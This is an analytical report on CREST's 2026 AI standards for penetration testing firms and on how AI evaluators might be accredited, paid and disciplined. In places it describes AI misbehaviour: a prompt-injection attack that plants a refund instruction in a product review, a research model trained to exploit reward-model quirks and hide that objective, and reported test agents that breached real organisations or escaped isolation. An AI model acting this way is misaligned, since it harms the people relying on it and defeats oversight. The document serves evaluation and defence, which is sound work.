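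CREST then launched an AI Charter for firms to sign, announcing it on 12 June in *60+ cybersecurity organisations become founding signatories of the CREST AI Charter* (Simpson, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine gives the date as 9 July, but CREST's own announcement is better evidence. About 60 firms signed at first, and more than 100 had signed by late August.

Signing the Charter is weak evidence that a firm follows good practice, because it involves no assessment. CREST describes the Charter as a voluntary commitment to support the principles publicly. CREST told Infosecurity Magazine that it hoped the Charter would make "regulation less necessary", which gives firms a reason to sign even if they don't follow the principles. Nick Benson, CREST's chief executive, accepted that the principles were only a start and wanted standards for assessing firms.

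On 28 July, Simpson (2026) announced two additions to CREST's accreditation standards. Domain 7 covers responsible AI use and is part of the general requirements for every accredited company. Annex B covers AI-enabled penetration testing and is an optional part of the penetration testing standard.

### What firms must show about their own use of AI

CREST sends out the standards only on request, but Kucinic describes both additions in some detail in *How Does Packetlabs Make its AI Use Clear to Clients?* He is vice-president of operations at Packetlabs, a Canadian testing firm that holds the new accreditation, so he has an interest in making it sound demanding.

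Domain 7 applies when AI could affect, for example, a client's confidentiality, the service or the tester's professional judgement. This includes even AI that only summarises a client's logs or screenshots. The firm must have a policy on AI, approve the tools its staff may use, restrict all others, and make sure staff understand what the tools do badly. These requirements would cover a tester pasting a draft report into a public chatbot.

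It is unclear how CREST checks Domain 7 at firms that were already members. Yearly renewal is light, so many of these firms may at first only have to declare that they comply.

Annex B has six parts. The lapses in the table are invented examples.

| Part of Annex B | What the firm must do | A lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Methodology | State where AI fits in and keep qualified testers responsible for the result | Testers use an AI tool that the methodology doesn't mention |
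| Scope | Keep AI within the systems the client agreed to | An AI tool follows a connection into a supplier's network and scans it |
| Client data | Control where data goes, including which country | Source code goes to a server abroad |
| Attack code | Control any attack code that AI writes | A tester runs AI-written code unread and crashes a live server |
| Findings | Have testers confirm each flaw and set its severity | The report includes a flaw that the AI made up |
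| Reports | Have an expert review everything before the client sees it | The recommended fix doesn't exist for the client's software |

These rules deal mainly with accuracy and safe conduct. The scope rule, for example, addresses the danger Duggan described at the gas utility, where human testers strayed into the pipeline controls. The rules do much less about missed flaws. A tester who checks 20 flaws reported by an AI tool may remove four false ones, but the check won't reveal flaws the tool missed. If testers come to trust the tool and search less themselves, a firm could follow every part of Annex B and still find fewer flaws than before.

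Annex B also excludes fully autonomous attacks, so a qualified person has to supervise. Kucinic does not say how closely. One tester might approve every command, while another might glance now and then at ten AI tools running at once. Because the annex is optional, a firm that lets AI attack unsupervised can choose not to apply for it, and would then have to meet Domain 7 but not the annex's stricter rules.

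A client can also ask a firm not to use AI at all. Packetlabs agrees to this but scopes and prices the job again, so the client may have to pay more to keep AI away from its data.

### The first ten firms

More than 50 members had started the process by the launch on 28 July. Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* names the first ten to hold the Annex B accreditation: Closed Door Security, ImmuniWeb, JUMPSEC, Packetlabs, Pentesys, REDSECLABS, Risk Associates, SECNORA, Solusec and Thoropass. All ten had it by early September, within about six weeks of the launch. CREST allows itself the same time to review an ordinary application. The other 40 or so members may have failed or may still have been waiting.

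Kucinic writes that the new standards changed how Packetlabs documented its work, but not how it performed assessments. He lists two new controls, direct supervision of AI-assisted testing and a manual check of every AI output, but presents them as reinforcing existing principles. If Packetlabs' experience is typical, the accreditation has so far identified firms that were already careful and improved few others.

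Some firms claim more for the badge than it covers. Solusec (2026) announced that clients would get "faster, more thorough testing, independently verified". By Solusec's own description, the assessment covered how the firm governs AI, secures client data and keeps a qualified human in charge, none of which shows how thorough its tests are. SecurityWorldMarket's *Crest launches additional cyber security AI standard* (2026) lists greater client confidence and a way to stand out in the market among the benefits CREST offers accredited firms, but it does not list finding more flaws.

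CREST wrote the requirements with its AI Working Group and drew on its members' experience. Simpson does not name the group's members, but CREST invites people to register interest in joining. It also promised the first accredited firms a chance to shape later versions. Working testers know how these tools go wrong, so their advice is useful, but they also know which rules would be expensive for their own firms. Clients have more to lose from a leak of their data, so CREST could give them seats in the group.

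### Testing a client's AI system

The standard for Security Testing of AI followed on 25 August. It applies to firms that test systems built on generative AI, including the large language models behind chatbots. Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers* says the standard exists because these systems have weaknesses an ordinary penetration tester may never have met. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker writes text that the model treats as an instruction.

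CREST requires a firm to show technical expertise, competent testers, a methodology, governance, quality controls and suitable tools (Tarre 2026, *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*). The firm also needs a process for identifying AI-specific risks and evidence to support its conclusions.

The standard covers the whole system around the model, including the application, the developers' instructions to the model, the data it retrieves, its memory, the tools it can use and any other system that acts on its output. This is sensible, because an easily fooled model could do far more harm if it could issue refunds than if it could only give opening hours.

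To get AI accreditation from CREST, a firm must already hold CREST's penetration testing accreditation or apply for it at the same time. Non-members may apply on the same terms. Much of an AI system is ordinary software, so its testers also need ordinary penetration testing skills. But a small firm that specialises in language models and never tests networks has to pay for an accreditation it would not otherwise need.

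### What an assessor might ask about a chatbot

Suppose a firm has tested a retailer's customer-service chatbot. The chatbot answers questions using the shop's help pages and product reviews, looks up orders, and can refund up to £50. An assessor judging that test could ask the following questions, based on Tarre's list and OWASP's *AI security testing*.

1. **What did you treat as part of the system?** A good answer includes the help pages, the reviews, the order database, the refund program and the software in which staff read the chats.
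2. **Who did the test, and which AI systems had they tested before?** Ten years of testing networks would not be enough of an answer.
3. **Did the refund limit work before you attacked it?** OWASP advises testers to check this, because otherwise they can't tell a control that fails under attack from one that never worked.
4. **Did you attack every route by which text reaches the chatbot?** A customer could type an instruction into the chat, or hide one in a product review for the chatbot to read later.
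5. **Did you try long conversations as well as single messages?** OWASP warns that a system can resist single messages and still give way over a series of them.
6. **What can you show the retailer?** It needs the full conversation, the version of the model and the number of attempts, so that its own staff can repeat the attack.

The number of attempts matters because a chatbot can answer the same message differently each time. Suppose a hidden instruction in a review produces an improper refund one time in 20. A tester who tries it ten times has a 60% chance of never seeing the refund, and one who tries it 60 times still has about a 5% chance. A report that prompt injection failed is therefore of little use to the retailer unless it includes the number of attempts.

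The assessor should also ask what fix the firm recommended. Giving the chatbot a firmer instruction never to refund more than £50 is a poor fix, because the next attacker may get it to ignore the instruction. A better fix is to make the refund program reject any larger refund the chatbot requests.

### Documents or performance

A firm could answer all six questions well on paper and still do poor tests. It can set out most of the items on Tarre's list in documents. Benson told Tarre that firms could "demonstrate their technical capabilities through independent assessment", which may mean a practical trial, but neither Tarre nor Compare the Cloud describes one. CREST has used a technical test for vulnerability assessment, so it knows how to run one.

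A trial for this standard would be fairly easy to build. CREST could set up a chatbot like the retailer's, plant flaws in it, and give each applicant a day to attack it over the internet. A firm that sent two testers at £1,100 a day each would lose £2,200 in income. CREST would have to change the flaws regularly to stop firms passing on the answers, as its exam leak showed.

Compare the Cloud's *CREST introduces first independent AI standards for accredited cybersecurity providers* points out that a firm that breaks the July requirements can face CREST's complaints and discipline process. But a client is unlikely to discover that a tester put the client's source code into an unapproved chatbot. CREST could find out if it asked to see the firm's records of its AI use.

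There is little independent opinion of the standards so far. Everyone Tarre quotes works for CREST or a member firm, as does everyone quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's report on the first ten. Tarre calls it an open question whether buyers will treat the accreditation as a useful filter. According to *RFC-124*, a discussion on Atlassian's developer forum, the software company let businesses that sell apps through its marketplace use security testers from a pre-approved CREST list so that it would not have to vet each tester itself. A buyer who relies on the list to save effort may not look closely at which accreditations a firm holds or what each one covers.

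### AI in threat-led tests

CREST also plans AI requirements for security monitoring, incident response, threat intelligence and threat-led testing. Its research on threat-led testing, published in November 2026, focused on finance and drew on answers from 26 providers. *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 81% of the providers used AI beyond experiments. None of the eleven regulated providers that answered a question about how much authority they gave AI let it carry out testing on its own, but one commercial provider did.

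Nearly all respondents (92%) thought a firm needed the client's explicit approval before sending its information to an outside AI service. Only 62% thought a firm needed that approval before letting AI act autonomously in a test. The gap is odd, since an autonomous tool on a bank's live systems could do at least as much damage as a leak.

Of the providers that used AI to imitate particular attackers, 86% said it made the imitation more accurate and realistic, though they were judging their own work. Pogorelec also describes how AI could make imitations less accurate and realistic, because models trained on the same material may give every attacker the same generic habits. A bank that paid to be tested against one criminal group might then face a mix of many groups' methods instead.

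Human supervision, which Annex B requires, can also distort a threat-led test. If an AI tool takes 200 actions in a simulated attack and each waits five minutes for a person's approval, the test takes almost 17 hours longer. This gives the bank's security staff more time to notice the intruder than they would have against a real attacker, who would use the same tool without waiting for approval. CREST's research recommends that firms record such changes to the test conditions and consider how they affect the conclusions about the bank's defences.

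## What the record suggests for accrediting AI evaluators

CREST's AI standards cover firms that test a business's chatbot or use AI in their own work. Meanwhile, lawmakers have begun to call for outside checks on the companies that build the most capable models. AI evaluators carry out these checks by testing an AI system or auditing its developer on behalf of others. The new rules mostly let developers decide which evaluators are good enough.

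### Who wants outside evaluators

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, as the first state law to require AI developers to hire an independent third party for annual audits. The law applies to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using over 10²⁶ computing operations. The audits begin in January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

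An Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a developer follows its own published plan for managing catastrophic risks. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes this as compliance with the companies' "own standards". A developer that wrote an easy plan could therefore get a clean report, much as some councils got short lists of flaws by narrowing the scope of their penetration tests.

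California's governor signed two bills on 9 September. AB 1405 sets up a public registry of AI auditors and, from January 2029, bars anyone not on it from selling a "covered AI audit", meaning an audit of the controls a developer needs to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). SB 813 tells a state agency to write criteria by January 2028 for designating expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". An earlier draft of SB 813, described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have created a commission to write standards for the audits themselves. The final act has no commission and does not require any developer to hire an auditor (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

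Three weeks later the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether safety controls operate as intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method and leaves the companies to agree on standards among themselves.

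The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) commits companies that sign its safety chapter to using qualified independent evaluators for models that could cause large-scale harm. It makes exceptions, including for a developer that searches early and finds nobody suitable. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about who should count as qualified and independent.

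The table lists each text's requirements for the evaluator. Two rows concern the wider quality system. ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 international standard, is for companies that certify other organisations' AI management systems, meaning their policies and procedures for AI. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) is a plan for the British AI assurance market.

| Text | Who must use an evaluator | What the evaluator must show |
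|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers, every year from 2028 | "Demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting specialists in the safety of advanced models; no financial interest in the developer |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody, but auditors must register from 2029 | A written procedure, independence, and staff who are competent as a group |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | Skill in assessing AI risks, expert staff and independence, under criteria due by 2028 |
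| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Independence, which the accord does not define |
| EU code of practice | Companies that sign, with exceptions | Expertise in the risk and in testing models, secure handling of information, confidentiality |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Nobody | Competence to audit AI management systems |
| UK roadmap | Nobody | Nothing yet; the government wants a code of ethics and a skills framework first |

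Only California plans an official list of approved evaluators. In Illinois, the developer picks an auditor it believes is competent, and would presumably have to defend the choice if the state's attorney general challenged it. Similarly, under the EU's DORA rules for threat-led tests, a bank judges whether its testers have the right expertise, but a supervisor watches every such test, and AI developers in Illinois have no such supervisor.

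### What to accredit

CREST accredits firms separately for each service. AI evaluation needs the same separation, because "audit" covers two different jobs. One is testing a model, for example to see whether it would help someone make a weapon. The other is examining the developer's records and controls, for example to see whether managers acted on a warning. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that technical evaluators and assurance professionals each have skills the other lacks, and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess a whole AI system. She runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance, but her argument also counts against firms like hers.

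ISO/IEC 42006 deals only with the second job. A national accreditor can use it to decide whether a company is fit to certify others, which is accreditation in the narrower ISO sense. A developer with a certified management system may still have a dangerous model, even if its procedures are excellent.

Some bodies sell both kinds of assessment. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* reports that in October 2026 BSI, the British standards body, added three services to its existing certificate for AI management systems. One tests whether a finished chatbot or summarising tool answers correctly. Another awards a certificate and a "Mark of Trust" for the way a company manages a product's risks. A customer who sees only the mark might think BSI had tested the product's answers. The penetration testing trade had the same problem with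 scans sold as tests. Giving each service a separate name would be an easy precaution.

The British schemes are a poorer guide to the size of the market. NCSC expects CHECK firms to test regularly, and CREST has hundreds of members with thousands of possible clients. Very few developers are large enough to fall under the Illinois act. If the six that signed the White House accord each bought one audit a year, and ten evaluators held accreditation, at least four of the ten would get no work from them in any given year. An accreditor that required a track record with large developers, as CBEST requires experience inside banks, would shut out almost every newcomer. It could instead count work on smaller developers' models, or on models that anyone can download, which an evaluator can test without asking permission.

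### Examining people with a planted objective

CREST's practical exams are easy to mark because the examiners planted the text that candidates have to find. An exam for AI evaluators would be harder to mark, because evaluators disagree about which behaviours matter and a worrying answer from a model may be a fluke.

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at Anthropic that came close to solving this problem. Researchers deliberately gave a language model an unwanted objective and asked others to find it. They first trained the model on invented documents describing dozens of quirks in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One such quirk was giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit many of these quirks, and it went on to exploit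 others that it had seen only in the documents. Its objective had become to get high scores from reward models, even when this made its answers worse for the user. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this objective when asked directly.

Four teams who knew nothing of the objective then had up to three days to look for worrying behaviour and its cause. Three could inspect the model's internal workings and training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the data, examined patterns of activity inside the model, and wrote prompts designed to draw the behaviour out. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find it.

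An accreditor could turn this into a practical exam by planting an objective in a model, giving each team of candidates the same access and time, and checking whether their reports identified it. Candidates would have to explain what they found, which CREST's hidden text does not require, and an assessor could question them as the Cyber Scheme's assessors do.

An exam with only one planted objective would be very unreliable. Suppose a good team finds the objective 75% of the time and a weak team 25%. A quarter of the good teams would fail and a quarter of the weak ones would pass. If each team examined five models and had to find the objective in at least three, about 90% of good teams would pass and about 10% of weak ones. But at three days per model, a team of four would spend 15 days on the exam and, at £1,100 a day each, lose £66,000 in income, which is more than a university group could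 afford. Shorter exercises, each with a simpler planted behaviour, would be more practical.

The fourth team may have been as skilled as the others and failed because it had less access. A pass with full access therefore does not show what the same people could achieve through messages alone, which is often all that outside evaluators get. An accreditor should set the exam at the level of access evaluators have in practice, or record the exam's level on the certificate. It could also use results from exams at both levels of access to show developers what evaluators miss when access is restricted.

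The exercise was also easier than the real task in one respect, because the researchers had planted the objective partly through documents describing it, which a team could find by searching the training data. A model that picked up an objective by accident might have no such documents in its training data. Seeded flaws in a network have a similar weakness. Each model with a planted objective would also lose its value once former candidates described it to colleagues, as CREST found with its exam notes, so the accreditor would have to keep training new ones.

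### Assessing firms, and keeping models inside the test

Many of CHECK's and CREST's criteria for firms apply to AI evaluators with little change. Evaluators see trade secrets and sometimes descriptions of how to misuse a model, so the accreditor should examine how they store information, screen staff and handle conflicts of interest. The EU code already calls for secure handling of information, and SB 813 requires the agency to consider cybersecurity lapses, among other matters, when it decides how to suspend an organisation. CREST's rule on professional indemnity insurance would also be sensible for AI evaluators.

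Safe conduct needs more attention than it gets in the new texts. In 2026 several tests of AI models caused harm outside the test. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models broke into real organisations because the evaluations had been set up wrongly. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, investigated a similar case at OpenAI in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. During a test of their hacking ability, hundreds of the company's AI agents that were meant to stay isolated from one another joined in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

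The nearest precedent is the accident at the gas utility, where the testers themselves left the agreed area. In an AI evaluation, the system under test may leave the agreed area while the evaluator isn't watching, and it has many chances to do so. If the system escapes in one run in 1,000 on average, an evaluation of 1,000 runs has a 63% chance of at least one escape. CREST's rule that firms must keep AI tools within the client's agreed systems addresses a related risk, but it depends on a tester who can supervise the tool.

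Containment is much easier to examine than skill at finding hidden objectives, because the accreditor would know all the right answers. It could give an applicant a test environment with several deliberate faults, such as an open route to the internet or a working password left in a file, and ask the applicant to find them before starting any model. It could also run a harmless program that tries to escape the environment, and time how long the applicant takes to notice and stop it. This is ordinary penetration testing, so CHECK or CREST testers could write and mark the exercise.

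Rare accidents would still be hard to measure. The accreditor would need evaluators to report how many runs they did and every time a model reached something it should not have. Developers should want this too, because their names appear in the news after an escape, whoever set up the test. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reported that it had temporarily halted outside evaluators' cyber tests, so even careful evaluators can lose access after an accident.

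Document reviews, which make up most of CREST's assessment, would probably work less well for AI evaluators. AB 1405 relies on them heavily. An applicant for the registry supplies contact details, a list of any certificates it holds, a description of up to 500 words, and a written procedure that gives the basis for any claim about the accuracy of its methods. The act requires competent staff but includes no exam. Nobody may sell a covered audit without registering, so the registry is a form of licensing, but its entry check looks about as light as the one for Singapore's penetration testing licence.

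### Who sees the reports

The NCSC reads a sample of CHECK reports, while CREST does not routinely review reports. An accreditor of AI evaluators could read every report, because one expert reviewer could easily read six reports on large developers a year.

Illinois gives the public some of the information it needs about AI audits. According to Latham & Watkins, the act requires the developer to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The report must name the people who did the audit and describe their conflicts of interest, their method, and the information they reviewed. CHECK clients see a similar account of scope and restrictions, but nobody publishes it. A rival evaluator could read an Illinois report and criticise the method in public, which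 has rarely been possible with penetration tests.

California's registry provides less information. The auditor delivers its report to the developer, and AB 1405 does not require either of them to publish it or send it to the state. The report must describe the limits of the audit, including any gaps in evidence or access, but the people who most need to know about those gaps may never see it. Under SB 813, each designated organisation files a yearly report with the agency and the legislature on its standards, methods and funding, but it doesn't have to report what it found.

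A penetration test report describes ways to break into one organisation. A report on an advanced model may describe a dangerous ability that other models share, so confidentiality matters more. Illinois lets the developer redact trade secrets and material that could endanger public safety, and the bill version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* exempts any unredacted audit report held by the state from freedom-of-information requests. These rules protect legitimate secrets, but they also let a developer decide, at least at first, which criticisms count as secret.

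The reviewer also needs the evidence behind the report. Illinois gives auditors access to all materials they reasonably need, but lets the developer require them to read on its premises and forbid copying or even note-taking. California requires registered auditors to keep the documents that support their results for ten years. An evaluator doing one audit for both states might find these rules hard to reconcile. The developer could keep the auditor's papers in a sealed archive on its own premises, which the accreditor could visit. NCSC had similar access under its older CHECK rules, which covered firms' premises and systems.

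### Who picks and pays

Like a penetration testing client or a business that takes card payments, an AI developer that wants an easy pass can look for a firm that will give one. Illinois and California have barred payments that depend on the result. Under SB 813, evaluators may charge reasonable market rates but "shall not accept terms" that tie payment to their findings.

That rule deals with only part of the problem. Suppose an evaluator earns $1 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the client for five more years. Even if the developer pays this year's fee whatever the evaluator reports, a harsh report puts $5 million of future income at risk. CREST has hundreds of members to pay its costs, but an evaluator with three clients may depend on each for a third of its income. It may also need the developer's goodwill to get useful access to the next model.

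The best evidence on how to weaken this dependence comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Factories there had to choose and pay a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, involving 473 factories. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. They also sent technicians to repeat some of the readings, and in the second year they paid auditors partly for accuracy.

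Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for soot and dust, when 59% did. Many false readings fell just under the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories responded by polluting less. The reform worked without a new exam or licence. The auditors already knew how to take readings but had, in effect, been paid to report false ones.

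CHECK and CREST focus mostly on testers' competence, but Knowles and colleagues traced poor penetration test reports to business decisions. If the same is true of AI evaluators, a difficult exam would not address the main cause of bad reports.

The experiment is a limited guide for AI evaluation. It changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would have achieved without the repeat readings. Repeat readings worked as a check because competent technicians get roughly the same result from the same chimney. Two competent AI evaluators may find different problems in the same model, as ten penetration testers did on the same university network, so a disagreement would not prove that either had lied. Gujarat also had plenty of auditors. If there are only five AI evaluators, and two of them helped design a developer's controls, AB 1405's ban on auditing one's own work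 leaves three to draw from.

Accreditation and random assignment of AI evaluators depend on each other. A developer that can't choose its evaluator will insist that everyone in the pool be competent and able to keep secrets, so some outside body has to decide who belongs in the pool. Developers will object to giving their most valuable information to a company they did not pick. A regulator could compromise by proposing three evaluators and letting the developer reject one.

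The money is a smaller obstacle. Under the Illinois act, the developer hires and pays its auditors. According to Latham & Watkins, the state will charge large developers a share of the cost of administering the act. It could raise that charge and pay the auditors itself. Even a modest change would help. For example, the independent board committee that the White House accord calls for could choose the evaluator, rather than leaving the choice to the team whose work is under review.

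### Who disciplines

When the exam notes leaked, a panel from CREST's member firms recommended what to do about another member, and CREST kept the investigator's full report private. California's AB 1405 instead makes a state agency responsible for discipline. Anyone can report a registered auditor's misconduct through the agency's website. The agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general, after giving the auditor written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. Auditors may not punish employees who report misconduct.

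Letting anyone file a complaint matters more for AI audits than for penetration tests. A poor penetration test harms the client who bought it, even if the client can't always tell, but an AI developer may be happy with a poor audit, and the people at risk are outside the contract. CREST's procedure accepts complaints only from clients, so if it were applied to AI audits, hardly anyone with a reason to complain would be able to.

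The registry treats one profession, licensed accountants, differently. They count as meeting its rules on independence and report contents if they follow their own professional standards, and the state's Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. This makes some sense because accountants have long experience of auditing. But Latham & Watkins warn that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety. A large accountancy firm will now find registration easier than a small laboratory that has this expertise.

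In Illinois the fines apply to developers, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Latham & Watkins describes no procedure for removing a bad auditor from the market. Fear of a fine may make a developer choose its auditor more carefully, but it might equally lead the developer to choose the auditor least likely to find a violation.

An accreditor will find it hard to carry out a threat of expulsion in a small market. CREST would still have more than 500 testing firms after expelling one, but expelling one of four AI evaluators would remove a quarter of the supply just before a deadline. Lesser penalties would be easier to impose, such as a fine, a published reprimand, a ban on the individuals responsible, or a requirement that a second evaluator repeat the work. The NCC Group case suggests that an accreditor should set these penalties in advance and decide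 early how much of an investigation to make public.

### Whether to accredit now

Supporters of outside oversight have argued for years that it depends on the institutions around the audit. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, compared audits in finance, health and the environment and concluded that AI audits alone were unlikely to hold anyone to account. In their account, whether an audit works depends on how auditors are selected and overseen and what they can access. Brundage and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want outsiders with deep access to check developers' safety claims, and propose four levels of assurance so that readers can tell a brief review from continuous verification. They also want the number of auditors to grow quickly without a fall in quality, which seems to require someone to check the auditors' work.

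Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic investor, supported both California bills as complementary. Citizen Portal reported that Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, speaking at a hearing on AB 1405, compared registered AI auditors to financial auditors and called the bill "a good first step".

Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told the same hearing that the registry was premature and that, without objective standards for judging auditors, it would "promote inconsistent or questionable audit quality". The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology companies, made a similar case about Illinois. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, the association argued that there was not yet a standard method, a class of qualified auditors or agreement about what counts as evidence. In its roadmap, the UK government considered professional certification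 the most promising way to raise quality but thought it too early to start a scheme.

Both groups of objectors speak partly for companies that would have to pay for audits, but the record of penetration testing gives them some support. CREST's Certified infrastructure exam did not cover macOS and containers until 2024, and AI methods change faster than networks do. An exam written in 2026 might reward techniques that evaluators abandon before the certificates expire. If regulators then required the certificate, evaluators would have to learn the old techniques to stay in business.

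The objection is weaker as a reason for doing nothing, because audits will start in Illinois in 2028 whether or not anyone has settled a method. Without a scheme, developers will choose auditors by price, reputation or expected leniency. Akerlof's model predicts that careful sellers are driven out of a market when buyers can't recognise quality, and the effect may be worse if developers can recognise careful auditors and would rather avoid them.

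Much of the dispute goes away if an accreditor separates what it can already judge from what it can't. It can check information security, conflicts of interest, containment of models under test, and whether a report states its scope and gaps. The methods for checking these are mature, and some come directly from CHECK. It can't yet reliably tell which evaluators are good at finding hidden problems in a model. For that, it could run planted-objective exercises as research for a few years, publish the results without names, and add a skills certificate if the same teams kept doing well. Desai describes a joint offering from the American accountants' institute and a company called AIUC that might help with the pace of change by retesting AI agents every quarter.

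If evaluators are accredited for conduct first, buyers may take the badge as proof of skill, as they may with CREST's Pathway stages. California's AB 1405 requires the state to publish a disclaimer that registration is not an endorsement of the auditor, and SB 813 requires one that the published criteria do not endorse any AI system. Few buyers will read these disclaimers. A name that describes the check, such as "approved for secure handling and containment", would probably do more to prevent the confusion.

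Accreditation could also shut out small evaluators. CREST's fees already weigh most heavily on small firms, and many of the people best able to examine AI models work in small non-profits and universities. SB 813 helps by naming academic institutions and non-profits among those who can qualify. Fees would still be a problem, because a scheme with ten members that cost £1 million a year to run would have to charge each of them £100,000. A levy on developers would let the scheme charge small evaluators almost nothing. Developers have far more money, and they need the evaluators' approval to be worth something. But they would then be funding the scheme, so the state would have to set and collect the levy.
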